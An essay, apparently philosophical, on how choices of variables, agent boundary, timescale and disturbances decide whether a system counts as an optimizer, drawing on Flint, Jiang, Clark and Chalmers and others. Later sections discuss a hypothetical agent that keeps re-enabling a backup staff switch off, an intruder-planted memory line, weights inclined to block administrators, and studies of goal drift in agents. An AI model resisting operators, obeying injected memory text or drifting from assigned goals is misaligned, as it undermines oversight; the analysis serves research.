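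The choice of variables can also change the number of agents. In an actor-critic system, a common machine learning design, a critic learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, and an actor learns to choose the actions that the critic rates highly. Kenton and colleagues' method finds two agents in this system. The critic's utility is the accuracy of its predictions and the actor's is the critic's rating, so neither agent's utility is the reward itself. A coarser model leaves out the critic and contains one agent that maximizes reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate.

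*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves that the coarse model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one, at least when the system makes a single decision. Every change to a mechanism in the coarse model corresponds to some change in the detailed one, and after both changes the two models give the same probabilities for the variables the coarse one keeps. The correct answer to whether any agent in the system has reward as its goal can therefore be "no" at one level of detail and "yes" at another.

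Some models are wrong. Kenton and colleagues discuss one that treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as an ordinary mechanism. The usual analysis of that model wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a coarse description can create agents. Suppose that none of the parts merged into a coarse variable ever changes its rule in response to changes elsewhere, and that the coarse model keeps every distinction between the inputs to that variable. Then the variable can't be an agent, except in the trivial sense that anything "maximizes" a constant. The condition about inputs matters because a fixed rule can otherwise seem to change. If a barrier opens only for red tickets but the description just records "a ticket", the barrier seems to change its policy whenever the proportion of red tickets changes.

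How well a coarse description works is partly an empirical matter. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that vote on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the results by treating each country as a single agent. When the countries decided by median vote, the prediction error was about 89% lower than the error from assuming that the change had no effect. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the prediction error was about 9% higher than that baseline. So whether it is useful to regard these countries as agents depends on the voting rule, not only on the modeller's taste.

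### How finely to state the goal

The target set raises a similar problem even after everyone has agreed on the variables. Rajcic and Søgaard ask what the mouse wants. It might want this piece of cheese, any piece, or only to stop being hungry, and it might want to eat the cheese now or claim it and eat it later. More generally, they ask how to distinguish a system whose goal is described by n propositions from one whose goal is described by those n and one more. For example, a tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain number of minutes.

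An extra proposition shrinks the target set of states. If it halves the set and the system still gets there, the score rises by one bit. The calm water in the bottle was an example, because "inside and calm" adds a proposition to "inside". A player who always wins quickly therefore seems to be a stronger optimizer for quick wins than for wins, even if she has never thought about speed.

Experiments can settle some of these questions. One can replace the cheese, delay it or feed the mouse first, and see what the mouse does. One could offer the tennis player a slow but safe way to win and a fast but risky one. But experiments can only distinguish two goals if some state in the model satisfies one goal and not the other. If the model records only whether the cheese is on the left or the right, "this cheese" and "any cheese" pick out the same states, so no experiment within that model can distinguish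 them.

Kenton and colleagues' method also requires that no value of one variable rule out a value of another. "The mouse eats cheese" and "the mouse eats food" break this rule, since the mouse can't eat cheese without eating food. A modeller can't include both to see which the method identifies as the utility, so they have to use variables such as "eats cheese" and "eats something else", which means deciding in advance how to divide foods into categories.

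### The simplest state space

A natural response is to use the simplest state space that describes the system adequately, although it isn't clear what "simplest" means here. That choice excludes the dummy bits, which make a description longer without predicting anything new, and it might let two laboratories settle on the same variables.

The ball in oil shows that the simplest description need not be the intuitive one. The ball's speed in x depends on its position, whereas its speed in y is constant, which is about as simple as a law of motion can get, and nothing shrinks in y. Which quantity seems artificial depends on which one we start with. We define y as the logarithm of x, but someone who had grown up with y would have to define x as e^y, and would find x artificial. The simplest description therefore depends on which quantities the language already has words for. A theorem limits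 how much the choice of language can change the length of a description, but only up to a constant, which may be larger than the length of the whole description of a ball in a bowl.

The purpose of the description also matters. A state space with one state is the simplest possible, but it is useless. To rule it out, we have to say what the description should predict, and people want to predict different things. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables that represent aspects of the environment "that we are concerned with". This is sensible, but it brings an observer's interests into the choice of frame. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

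A billiards player wants to know where the balls will stop, while someone waiting to cover the table only wants to know whether they have stopped. If each uses the simplest description that answers their own question, the table fails Flint's test under the player's description and passes it under the other person's.

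## The choice of boundary between agent and environment

People who agree on the variables may still disagree about which belong to the optimizer and which to the world it acts on. Flint mostly avoids this question by treating everything as one system, but he also uses the term "duality" for how cleanly a system divides into an engine, which does the optimizing, and an object, which is optimized.

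A robot that moves a vase has a high degree of duality. The robot is the engine and the vase is the object, and interfering with each has a different effect. If someone moves the vase, the robot can usually adjust, but a tiny change to the robot's memory may stop the whole process.

A tree doesn't divide in this way. Flint imagines one growing in a sealed region 100 metres on each side. The tree tends towards its full size, even if someone removes leaves or branches or cuts it off at the base. Natural selection may explain how the seed came to exist, but it isn't a part of the region that drives the tree's growth. The tree's DNA is inside the region, but it can't make proteins without the rest of the cell or collect water without the rest of the tree. Damaging the DNA in one cell also makes little difference, because every other cell has a copy.

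One of Flint's readers considered using this difference as a test, under which a system contains an optimizer if it withstands changes to the object but not to the engine. But the reader noticed that a well-built AI would fail this test, because it would keep working if one of its servers went down.

Even for a robot, the boundary between agent and environment is not obvious, because its charger, its map and the computer it connects to could all go on either side. Abel and colleagues mention the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. If she is feeling her way in the dark, the stick works much like a finger, but if she is looking for firewood, it is just another object.

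### Where a learning program ends

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for picking actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward on average. Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that one can often move the line between agent and environment without changing the program. For example, a program that learns to play video games often shrinks the screen image before passing it to a neural network. The shrinking can count as part of the agent, which then receives the full image, or as part of the environment, in which case the agent receives the smaller one.

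Suppose a game starts with two doors, each leading to a room with a red lever and a blue lever. One lever gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. The red lever gives the reward 90% of the time in the left room and 60% of the time in the right room. A small lamp shows which lever will give the reward, but it disappears when the program shrinks the image. The program learns to go left and pull the red lever, which gives an average reward of 0.9.

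If the shrinking belongs to the environment, no policy can use the lamp, so the program plays optimally. If the shrinking belongs to the agent, the environment shows the lamp and an optimal policy earns 1 by following it, so the program falls short. The choice of boundary changes only how the program compares with the best possible policy. The program's average reward is 0.9 in both descriptions because, as Jiang notes, one can measure the reward of a fixed policy just by running it.

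The boundary also changes what goal the program seems to have. If the shrinking is outside the boundary, the left door is worth 0.3 more than the right one, so the program has a reason to prefer it. If the shrinking is inside, an optimal agent does equally well through either door, and the preference for the left seems arbitrary. This causes a problem when one program learns by imitating another. An expert that sees the lamp wins through either door, so its choice of door doesn't help a learner that can't see the lamp. Jiang constructs such a case, in which an optimal expert's demonstrations are completely useless to the learner.

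Even mathematical guarantees can depend on the boundary. In Jiang's smallest example, a learner meets two equally likely situations that it can't tell apart. There is only one action, which pays 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second, and the learner predicts 0.5 every time. If the boundary hides the difference between the situations, the prediction is exactly right on average, and the standard analysis guarantees a reward of 0.5. If the boundary reveals the difference, the mean squared error of the prediction is 0.25, and with unlimited data the guarantee becomes

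0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5.

This is true but worthless, since the reward can't be negative. The learner and its data are the same in both cases.

Random-number generators raise a similar problem. Suppose an agent bets on the roll of a simulated die. If the agent can't see the generator, the best policy wins one time in six. If the generator's internal state counts as part of what the agent observes, the next roll is predictable and the best policy always wins. Jiang calls this extreme "boundary 0". Every reinforcement learning problem has a version of it, in which all the chance events happen at the start and the ideal agent knows their outcomes.

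Some game-playing programs plan a move by saving a copy of the game's memory, trying out a move and restoring the copy. If the copy includes the state of the random number generator, the trials accidentally reveal dice rolls that no real player could foresee. A program could instead reproduce the observations and actions from the beginning of the game, which restores only what a player could have known. Both are legitimate ways to return to "the same state", but they assume different boundaries between agent and environment.

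The boundary can also run through the network itself, as in an example that Abel and colleagues credit to Jiang. The agent could include the generator and every layer of the network, or only the last few layers, in which case the early layers are part of the environment the agent observes. If the early layers discard the information about the lamp, moving the boundary past them has the same effect as moving it past the shrinking step.

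More data won't necessarily reveal the right boundary. Jiang imagines a long series of situations, each followed by a reward of 0 or 1. Either a coin flip decides each reward, or a fixed rule assigns one to each situation. If no situation occurs twice, no one can tell these two possibilities apart from the data. However much data there is, the number of possible situations could be large enough that a repeat is unlikely. Recreating a situation would solve the problem, but that requires deciding what counts as the same situation, which depends on the boundary.

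### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have long argued about where to draw this line for people. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) discuss the game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players need about a second to rotate a shape in their heads, but only about 0.3 seconds to choose a button and rotate the shape on the screen. They often use the button to find out whether a shape fits, not just to position it. A brain implant that rotated shapes would seem to be part of the player's thinking, so Clark and Chalmers ask why the button should be different. According to their parity principle, a part of the world is part of a person's thinking if it does something we would readily call thinking had it happened in the head.

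Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address. They think that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, and that Otto believed it before he opened his notebook. Saying instead that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook would add the same unnecessary step to the explanation of nearly everything he does.

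Clark and Chalmers count only some of the things a person uses as part of her mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without it when it is relevant, can consult it easily and automatically trusts what it contains. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, although they are less sure that this condition is necessary. The internet would fail several of these conditions for most people. In some intermediate cases, they think there may be no definite answer, or the answer may depend on the standards of the conversation.

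Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object that this confuses being connected to a process with being part of it. A nerve makes a muscle contract by releasing a chemical signal, but that release is not part of the contraction. Similarly, Otto can depend on his notebook without it being part of his mind. Showing that it is part of his mind requires an account of what makes a process cognitive.

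They propose that cognition must involve representations whose meaning doesn't derive from social convention. The words in a notebook mean something only because people use them in a certain way, whereas a thought about a tree, in their view, gets its meaning in some more natural way. They also argue that brains process information very differently from tools, and that tools differ greatly from each other, so one science is unlikely to cover them all. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes something cognitive.

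Clark replied that a notebook and a brain might follow the same principles at the level of storing and retrieving information, but Adams and Aizawa answer that this possibility isn't evidence. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark argues that Adams and Aizawa's positive account rules out extended minds only by adding implausible claims. Piredda (2017) also defends the extended mind in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*. In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind confuses connection with membership, but they think it is still a good question when cognition spreads across a closely connected system. They answer that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it means.

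The accusation of a fallacy seems too quick. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga, not because he is connected to it. Adams and Aizawa are right, though, that Clark and Chalmers's argument depends on which similarities matter.

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, defends embedded cognition as an alternative. On this view, thinking depends on the environment far more than people used to assume, but it happens inside the organism. For example, someone who wants to talk to his only companion in a room can look for the one thing that moves instead of comparing everything he sees with a detailed memory of her face. The room makes his task easier, but it isn't part of him. Similarly, one has to know about the German economy of the 1920s to fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland,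 but that economy wasn't part of the invasion.

Rupert argues that we should keep the more conservative view unless the extended view explains more. He also thinks Clark and Chalmers's last condition leads to a dilemma. If Otto must have consciously accepted an entry, something inside his head has a special status after all, but if he needn't have, the mind may expand to include far too much.

Everyone in this debate can agree that Otto goes to 53rd Street because of the entry in his notebook, and that he would have gone to 51st Street if the entry had listed that address instead. A definition of optimization that considers only where a system tends to end up can include or exclude the notebook, as long as the choice is stated. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires the system to represent its objective internally. If Otto's notebook contained his goals as well as addresses, whether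 he was an optimizer could depend on whether the notebook counted as part of the system.

### Looking for the boundary in the dynamics

Some researchers hope to avoid this dispute by calculating the boundary from how a system behaves. One popular tool is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates some inner variables from the outer ones. Once we know the state of the blanket, the outer variables provide no further information about the inner ones:

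P(inner, outer | blanket) = P(inner | blanket) × P(outer | blanket).

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have treated the senses and muscles of an organism as a blanket between its inside and its surroundings.

We can apply this to Otto with a simple chain in which the museum's location determines the entry in his notebook, the entry affects his brain, and his brain determines where he walks. If there are no other links, the entry is a blanket between the museum and Otto's brain, and his brain is a blanket between the entry and his walk. Every intermediate step in the chain is a blanket, so we could put the notebook on either side of the boundary between agent and environment.

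The blanket also depends on which variables the model includes. If the model records only whether the notebook is open, the notebook no longer separates Otto from the museum, because the museum's location still helps to predict where he will go. In a related criticism, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued in 2022 that a Markov blanket is first a property of a model, so finding one doesn't show that the system being modelled has a boundary there.

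In 2020, David Krakauer and colleagues proposed measuring a system's individuality by how much information its present state carries about its next state. If S is the proposed system and E its environment, one version is the mutual information I(Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁), the number of bits by which knowing the present state reduces our uncertainty about the next one. Another version, I(Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁ | Eₜ), counts only the information we don't already get from the environment.

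The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose the wind blows steadily from either the north or the south, with equal probability, and a weathervane points into it. We can predict the vane's direction a minute from now from its direction today, so the first measure, which ignores the environment, is one bit. But if we already know the wind, looking at the vane doesn't improve the prediction, so the second measure, which takes the environment as known, is zero. Now suppose a lamp has a button that switches it on if it is off and off if it is on, and someone flips a coin to decide whether to press it. The lamp's present state alone doesn't help us predict its next state, so the first measure is zero. If we also know whether the person presses the button, we can predict the next state exactly from the present one, so the second measure is one bit. Krakauer and colleagues treat the two measures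 as capturing different forms of individuality, which is reasonable, but someone who wants a single boundary still has to choose between them.

Choosing the boundary with the most bits doesn't work either. If we add a locked box to the system, with a coin inside that could show heads or tails, both measures rise by one bit because the coin stays as it is. We could keep adding unchanging things until very little was left outside. Dummy variables cause a similar problem in Flint's definition.

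Martin Biehl's work on how to define agents offers a way to keep out the coin. It scores a pattern, such as a particular entry in the notebook on Monday and the same entry on Tuesday, by how much more likely the whole pattern is than it would be if its parts were independent:

log₂ [P(whole) / (P(part 1) × P(part 2) × …)].

The final score is the lowest one from any way of splitting the pattern into parts. If there are 1,024 equally likely entries and the entry never changes, the whole pattern has probability 1/1,024. It would have probability 1/1,024² if the two days were independent, so it scores ten bits. If we add the coin, the score falls to zero because we can split the coin off from the rest without losing anything. The method can also follow something that moves, such as notes that Otto copies into a new notebook.

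This score doesn't give Otto a sensible boundary. If the sign outside the museum, the entry and Otto's destination always agree, the three together also score ten bits, but hardly anyone would say that the sign is part of Otto. The score also depends on the probabilities in the model. And since a stone's parts go together at least as reliably as a person's, we can at best use such a score to decide what counts as one thing, not whether that thing is an agent.

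### Several boundaries on one world

Scott Garrabrant, who has worked with Demski on the theory of agents, takes a different approach. His Cartesian frames don't identify the correct boundary, but make it possible to compare several boundaries on the same world. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of ways the agent could be, a set E of ways the environment could be, and a rule that gives the resulting world for each pair. We can write it as a table. Suppose Otto's brain either follows the notebook or ignores it, in which case he stays at home:

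| | Entry: 53rd Street | Entry: 51st Street |
|---|---|---|
| **Follow the notebook** | reaches the museum | goes elsewhere |
| **Ignore the notebook** | stays at home | stays at home |

If the agent is Otto's brain, the rows are its options and the columns are the environment's. An agent can ensure an outcome if one of its options leads to that outcome whatever the environment does. Otto's brain can ensure that he misses the museum, by ignoring the notebook, but can't ensure that he gets there. If we treat the notebook as the agent instead, we swap the rows and columns. The notebook can also ensure that he misses the museum, by containing the wrong entry, but only the brain and the notebook together can ensure that he gets there.

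In this table, the brain and the notebook have equal power over whether Otto reaches the museum. This seems wrong only because we know that Otto has options the table leaves out. If we add a row in which he asks a passer-by for directions, he can ensure that he reaches the museum whatever the notebook contains, while the notebook still can't ensure it. The question about the boundary is therefore partly about which alternatives we allow each side.

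A frame describes what an agent could ensure, not what it tends to do, so it isn't a definition of optimization. One of Flint's readers suggested combining the two ideas by defining an optimizing agent as one whose actual option leads into a small target set for a large part of the possible environments. Under this definition, it is clear whether an agent counts as optimizing within a given frame, but the answer could still differ between frames.

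### A language model with a memory file

A language-model agent has more possible boundaries than Otto. It has weights and a sampling loop, which repeatedly runs the weights on the text so far, picks the next piece of text and adds it. Many agents also have a memory file they can read and edit, and tools for searching the web or running commands.

Suppose a company uses such an agent to look after a server. Every night a scheduler starts a new session, and the loop gives the model the memory file, which contains a note to keep the backup running. The model checks the backup and restarts it if necessary. The session then ends, and the loop discards its text. Someone else at the company keeps switching the backup off, but by morning it is on again. The whole arrangement, including the server, passes Flint's test. But whether the agent has a goal that persists from one night to the next depends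 on what we count as the agent.

| What counts as the agent | Does it have the goal of keeping the backup running? |
|---|---|
| Weights | No. They are the same before and after someone writes the note |
| Weights and sampling loop | Only during a session, after reading the note |
| Weights, loop and memory file | Yes, from night to night, as long as the note is there |
| Weights, loop, file and tools, including the scheduler | Yes, and the agent also starts its own sessions |

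The choice of boundary matters because it affects what we predict will happen when someone changes a part. If the company deletes the note, the behaviour stops even though the weights are intact. If it replaces the model with an equally capable one from another supplier, the behaviour continues. The note therefore carries this goal from night to night, but it can do nothing by itself, rather like the DNA of Flint's tree.

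Krakauer and colleagues' measures show the same thing. Suppose the file assigns the model one of two jobs, with equal probability, and never changes. Tonight's job then gives us one bit of information about tomorrow's. But if the file is part of the environment and we know its contents, tonight's job adds no information. The weights and loop then resemble the weathervane, and the file resembles the wind. If we move the file inside the boundary, the system carries that bit itself, and both measures are at least one bit.

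A developer can also check Clark and Chalmers's conditions. The loop provides the file every night, so the model has reliable and easy access to it. It is less certain whether the model automatically trusts the file. The model might follow any note, or it might treat notes as unverified text and compare them with the company's instructions. In the second case, the file is more like a guidebook than like Otto's notebook.

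Clark and Chalmers's remaining condition, past acceptance, matters if an intruder has added a line to the file. The agent never accepted that line in an earlier session, so whether the new goal is the agent's own depends on whether past acceptance is necessary. Clark and Chalmers leave the same question open for a notebook that someone has tampered with. The answer may matter to the company when it looks for who is responsible, but the agent will do the same thing either way.

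Adams and Aizawa's condition is harder to apply. They would presumably leave the file out, because the note consists of ordinary words, whose meaning derives from convention. But the model learned from text that people wrote, and it isn't obvious that anything in its weights has meaning independent of convention. If nothing does, their condition excludes the entire machine and can't locate a boundary within it. Rupert would treat the weights and loop as the agent and the file as something it exploits, unless a wider boundary explains more. That works well enough for a single agent. But if the company runs 50 sessions at once from the same file, a narrow boundary gives 50 short-lived agents that happen to share a goal, while a wide one gives a single agent with one lasting goal. The wide boundary makes it easier to explain why all 50 sessions change course when someone edits one line of the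 file.

Goals can also be in the weights. Suppose training left the weights with a tendency to block administrators, as in Rajcic and Søgaard's example. That tendency might appear with any note or none, and it would disappear if the company replaced the weights. The same machine would then have two persisting goals with different boundaries. A developer who tests the weights with an empty memory file could find the tendency to block administrators but would miss the goal of keeping the backup running. If she tests the complete agent, she could find both, but she would have to swap the parts one at a time to learn which goal will remain after the next update.

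## The choice of timescale

A goal that lasts from one night to the next may not last a year, and the same is true of much simpler targets. Flint's tree grows towards its full size for decades, but then it dies and rots. In *The ground of optimization*, the essay that sets out his definition, Flint accepts that no optimizing system lasts forever. If we seal one in a chamber, its power source runs down, its materials break up, and eventually the chamber contains only a uniform mixture of gases. He admits that in this sense there are no optimizing systems.

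He doesn't consider this problem very serious. People say that a regulator keeps a house at a certain temperature without adding that the house and the regulator will one day be gas. Besides assuming an outside power source, he suggests fixing a time T and counting a system as optimizing if it tends towards its target up to T.

Even if the definition accounts for the power source, it still needs a time horizon T, because a regulator with unlimited electricity eventually rusts. T can also be too short. The ball in oil takes 4.6 seconds to reach its target from the rim, so it fails the definition if T is only one second. Any T above 4.6 seconds gives the same result if nothing disturbs the ball, so the choice hardly matters then, but it matters much more if something keeps disturbing the ball.

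### A ball that sometimes escapes

If a motor keeps shaking the bowl at random, some run of pushes will eventually carry the ball over the rim, and we need to know how long that takes. A reviewer of Flint's essay called the clause about perturbations redundant, because a system must still tend towards its target after any push that leaves it in the basin, but this argument doesn't cover pushes that never stop.

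The physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out the answer in 1940. Roughly,

escape time ≈ settling time × e^(h/s),

where h is the energy the ball needs to climb to the rim and s is the typical energy the shaking gives it. The time grows exponentially because random pushes mostly cancel out. To climb, the ball needs a run of pushes that happen to go the same way, and each further bit of height requires the luck to continue, which multiplies the odds against it.

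The ball settles in about a second. If h is ten times s, the mean escape time is roughly e¹⁰ seconds, or about six hours, although the exact shape of the bowl can make it several times longer or shorter. Halving h would reduce the escape time to about two and a half minutes, and doubling h would increase it to about 15 years.

The shaken ball never comes to rest, so the target set has to be wider than a millimetre. The ball spends about 97% of its time within 5 cm of the middle. Over a minute, the chance that it leaves the bowl is about 1 in 370, so it is reasonable to say that the bowl holds the ball at the bottom. Over a week, the ball would leave about 27 times if someone kept putting it back.

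A longer horizon can also create a target. Suppose a deeper bowl sits next to the first, the only way out of either is over the rim between them, and the ball needs 15 times s to climb out of the deeper one. Climbing out then takes about 38 days on average. Over a minute, the ball stays in whichever bowl it starts in. Over a week, it almost always ends up in the deeper bowl, and it goes back there if someone moves it to the shallower one. The system therefore optimizes for the ball being in the deeper bowl over a week, but not over a minute.

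Physicists call a system ergodic if, given enough time, it visits every part of its state space. Trajectories in such a system eventually spread out, so *Defining optimization* suggests that optimization may be a temporary property of a trajectory. The ball in a single bowl would then be optimizing only between escapes.

This doesn't make the horizon arbitrary, because with an escape time of six hours, any horizon between ten seconds and ten minutes gives practically the same verdict. If h were equal to s, the ball would escape after about three seconds, and any horizon long enough for it to settle would also give it a good chance of escaping. Reporting the settling time and the escape time is probably more informative than giving a single yes or no.

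### A satellite that comes down

Flint gives a satellite as an example of a system that isn't optimizing, because after a nudge it follows a slightly different orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one. That is correct over a few hours. But over months or years, drag from the thin air a few hundred kilometres up brings down an unpowered satellite in low orbit. If we describe the satellite by its height, it then tends towards the same end from a wide range of orbits, even after small nudges. By Flint's test, it is an optimizing system for coming down, much like the ball in oil. If people on the ground use its engines to restore its height every few weeks, it passes as an optimizing system for staying up.

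Later in the same essay, Flint mentions a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, which he describes as a system that eventually loops through states within the target set. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier verdict. In mathematics, a stable limit cycle attracts the trajectories near it. A pendulum clock has one, because its mechanism restores the usual swing after someone pushes the pendulum. A satellite without drag or engines has infinitely many possible orbits side by side, and none of them attracts the others. The slip is easy to make because the clock and the satellite look alike until something disturbs them, so we have to push each one and wait to see the difference.

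### Optimizers that answer in one go

One of Flint's readers objected to his definition requiring time at all. A program can find the lowest point of a function by deriving a formula for its slope and solving for where the slope is zero, without ever having a rough answer to improve.

The function x² − 6x + 10 has slope 2x − 6, which is zero at the minimum, so a one-shot program can find the minimum by halving 6 to get 3. An iterative program using gradient descent starts from a guess and repeatedly moves downhill by a quarter of the slope, which halves its distance from 3 each time. From 11 it goes to 7, 5, 4 and 3.5. If someone changes its guess to 19 along the way, it goes to 11, 7 and 5, and still approaches 3. If someone changes the 6 to an 8 just before the one-shot program halves it, the program outputs 4 and stops.

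Flint asked why it was an objection that the definition requires time, and whether it was just inelegant that nobody can tell from a single instant whether optimization is happening. The reader replied that the problem of finding a function's highest value doesn't mention time, so it would be surprising if the definition had to. A system that tries many options in parallel and picks the best raises the same difficulty. Someone else proposed calling anything that finds the highest value a "maximizer" and reserving "optimizer" for things that improve step by step. That would make the terms clearer, but a developer worried about what her network might do has reason to care about both kinds of system.

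Another commenter asked why the computer's initial state couldn't serve as the starting point, since even a one-shot program takes the computer through a series of states. It can, because the program replaces whatever number is in the output cell with 3, so there is a basin and a smaller target set. The program still fails Flint's test because it doesn't recover if someone interferes with the calculation.

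A system that can't recover from a disturbance over a short time may recover over a longer one. Suppose a heating controller uses a formula to calculate the best valve setting once a minute. If someone corrupts one calculation, the house gets the wrong amount of heat until the next calculation corrects the setting. No single calculation can recover from the corruption, but over an hour the house and its controller do, so together they count as an optimizing system. Flint says that a neural network that identifies faces in a single pass is not an optimizing system. A language model also produces each token in a single pass, but it runs in a loop that feeds each token back in as input, so we can't rule it out on the same grounds.

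### Fixed or adaptive

Many accounts of agency require a system to adapt, and whether it does also depends on the timescale. The reviewer of Flint's essay thinks that agency is optimization plus learning, because an agent can steer a class of possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive to something, and that the question is what. A policy that assigns one action to each input is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, since its action can change with its input. But it is also a fixed function, because the same input always leads to the same action. Abel and colleagues cite a more general result, a 2023 theorem that any policy can count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes in behaviour we regard as meaningful.

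A thermostat might turn the heating on below 20 degrees and raise this threshold by 0.1 degrees each time someone presses a "too cold" button. On an evening when nobody presses the button, it follows a fixed rule. Over a winter with 15 presses, the threshold rises to 21.5 degrees, so the rule changes. But we could also say that the thermostat always follows the same rule, "heat if the temperature is below 20 + 0.1n", where n is the number of presses so far. Whether it has learned anything therefore depends on whether we count past presses as part of its input.

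The same is true of a language model. While it writes one response, its weights stay the same, so a given text always leads to the same probabilities for what comes next. During a long task, the model's actions and their results are added to the text, and the model may change course. Over successive training runs, the developer changes the weights, and therefore how the model responds to a given text. Anyone who asks whether a model keeps its goal should therefore specify the period they mean.

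### Goals that drift during a task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this question over a single long task. Their agents managed a portfolio in a simulated stock market, with instructions either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. News articles and emails then pushed them towards the other goal without ordering them to switch. The drift score measures how far the share of the budget invested in stocks that fit the assigned goal falls below the share in a run without this pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

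The study tested four models from 2024, running each test 20 times with different random seeds. After 30 simulated quarters with simple instructions, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agents that this was their "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

The agents did worse when they had to return to a goal after a break. In another test, they were told to minimize emissions in the long run but to pursue profit first, for up to 64 quarters, or over 90,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). They then had ten quarters to go back to minimizing emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 quarters. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, but in the hardest conditions it kept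 a few stocks that it should have sold.

The right unit of time is not obvious here. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared, so the amount of text seems to matter little. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. They suspect that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant. If they are right, we should measure the horizon in past actions rather than in tokens.

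In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and a different score, based only on what the agent holds at each step. An agent that drifts completely for ten quarters and then fully recovers scores zero at the end, but its average over all 30 quarters would be about a third. The final score is better for judging whether the agent has the right goal now, and the average for judging how much harm it has done.

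Apart from GPT-4o-mini, every model Menon and colleagues tested showed practically no drift under pressure, but each was tested in only ten runs of 30 quarters. An agent with a constant 1% chance per quarter of starting to drift would have about a 5% chance of getting through all 300 quarters without drifting, yet it would almost certainly drift at some point in a task of 1,000 quarters. The chance may not be constant, though. If agents copy their past behaviour, a long record of following the goal could make drift less likely.

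A record of drift may have the same effect. Menon and colleagues took a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 quarters and let other models continue it for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal in their own runs, generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a similar test with a temporary goal, most models did worse after a first phase of 32 quarters than after one of 16. Many put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, but ten quarters are too few to show whether the agents would eventually have sold them. The effect also depends on the task. When the agents ranked patients in a simulated emergency room, nearly all of them recovered after taking over from a drifted agent.

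Qwen3's weights were the same in the runs where it followed the goal and the runs where it didn't. If we watch one task, it seems to pursue profit in some runs and stop pursuing it in others. It may have been following one fixed rule if we compare many tasks, something like "carry on as the record suggests", and behaved differently because the records differed.

Neither experiment involves training. Arike and colleagues tested only goals that came from instructions, and they recommend that others study goals that models acquire in training. But when another model takes over from GPT-4o-mini, the weights change while the record stays, as also happens if a company updates a model halfway through a task. The drift continued when Qwen3 and Gemini took over, although different weights had produced it.

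## The choice of disturbances the system must withstand

Besides setting a time horizon for how long a system must keep to its target, someone has to choose which disturbances it must withstand during that time. This choice can change whether the system counts as an optimizer, since a ball that recovers from every push may still never get past a fence.

Twentieth-century biologists and philosophers tried to define goals by resistance to disturbance. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow analysed purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback, in which a system uses its distance from a target to correct its course. Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, Richard Braithwaite in 1953 and Ernest Nagel in 1961 and 1977 developed related accounts. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes Nagel's version, which is based on plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic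 if the system can reach its goal from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if the system adjusts to whatever threatens to keep it from the goal.

The standard example is human blood, which stays at about 90% water. The kidneys remove water faster after a long drink, and the muscles release more water after heavy sweating. Flint's definition has nearly the same two parts, but it uses the basin of attraction instead of plasticity and recovery from perturbations instead of persistence.

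### The pendulum objection

Defining goal-directed systems as those that are plastic and persistent includes too much. A pendulum with some friction is plastic because it comes to rest at its lowest point from any starting angle, and persistent because it does so again after a gust of wind. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem, because almost anything that settles into an equilibrium meets both conditions.

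Nagel did not want to call the pendulum goal-directed, because the label would then fit "well nigh all processes" and distinguish nothing. One could narrow the label by requiring that somebody care where the system ends up, but then whether a system is goal-directed would depend on the observer. Bedau objects that an undiscovered organism has goals even though nobody cares about them, and that caring about a marble in a bowl doesn't give the marble a goal.

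Nagel's own answer was that the variables governing the system must be independent, so that within limits any value of one is compatible with any value of the others. The ball in oil shows what this condition is meant to exclude. One simple law ties the compensation to the disturbance, because the ball's inward speed equals its displacement. At 3 cm from the middle, it has to move at 3 cm per second. No similar law seems to tie the kidneys to the blood, since kidneys could in principle work at any rate whatever the blood contains.

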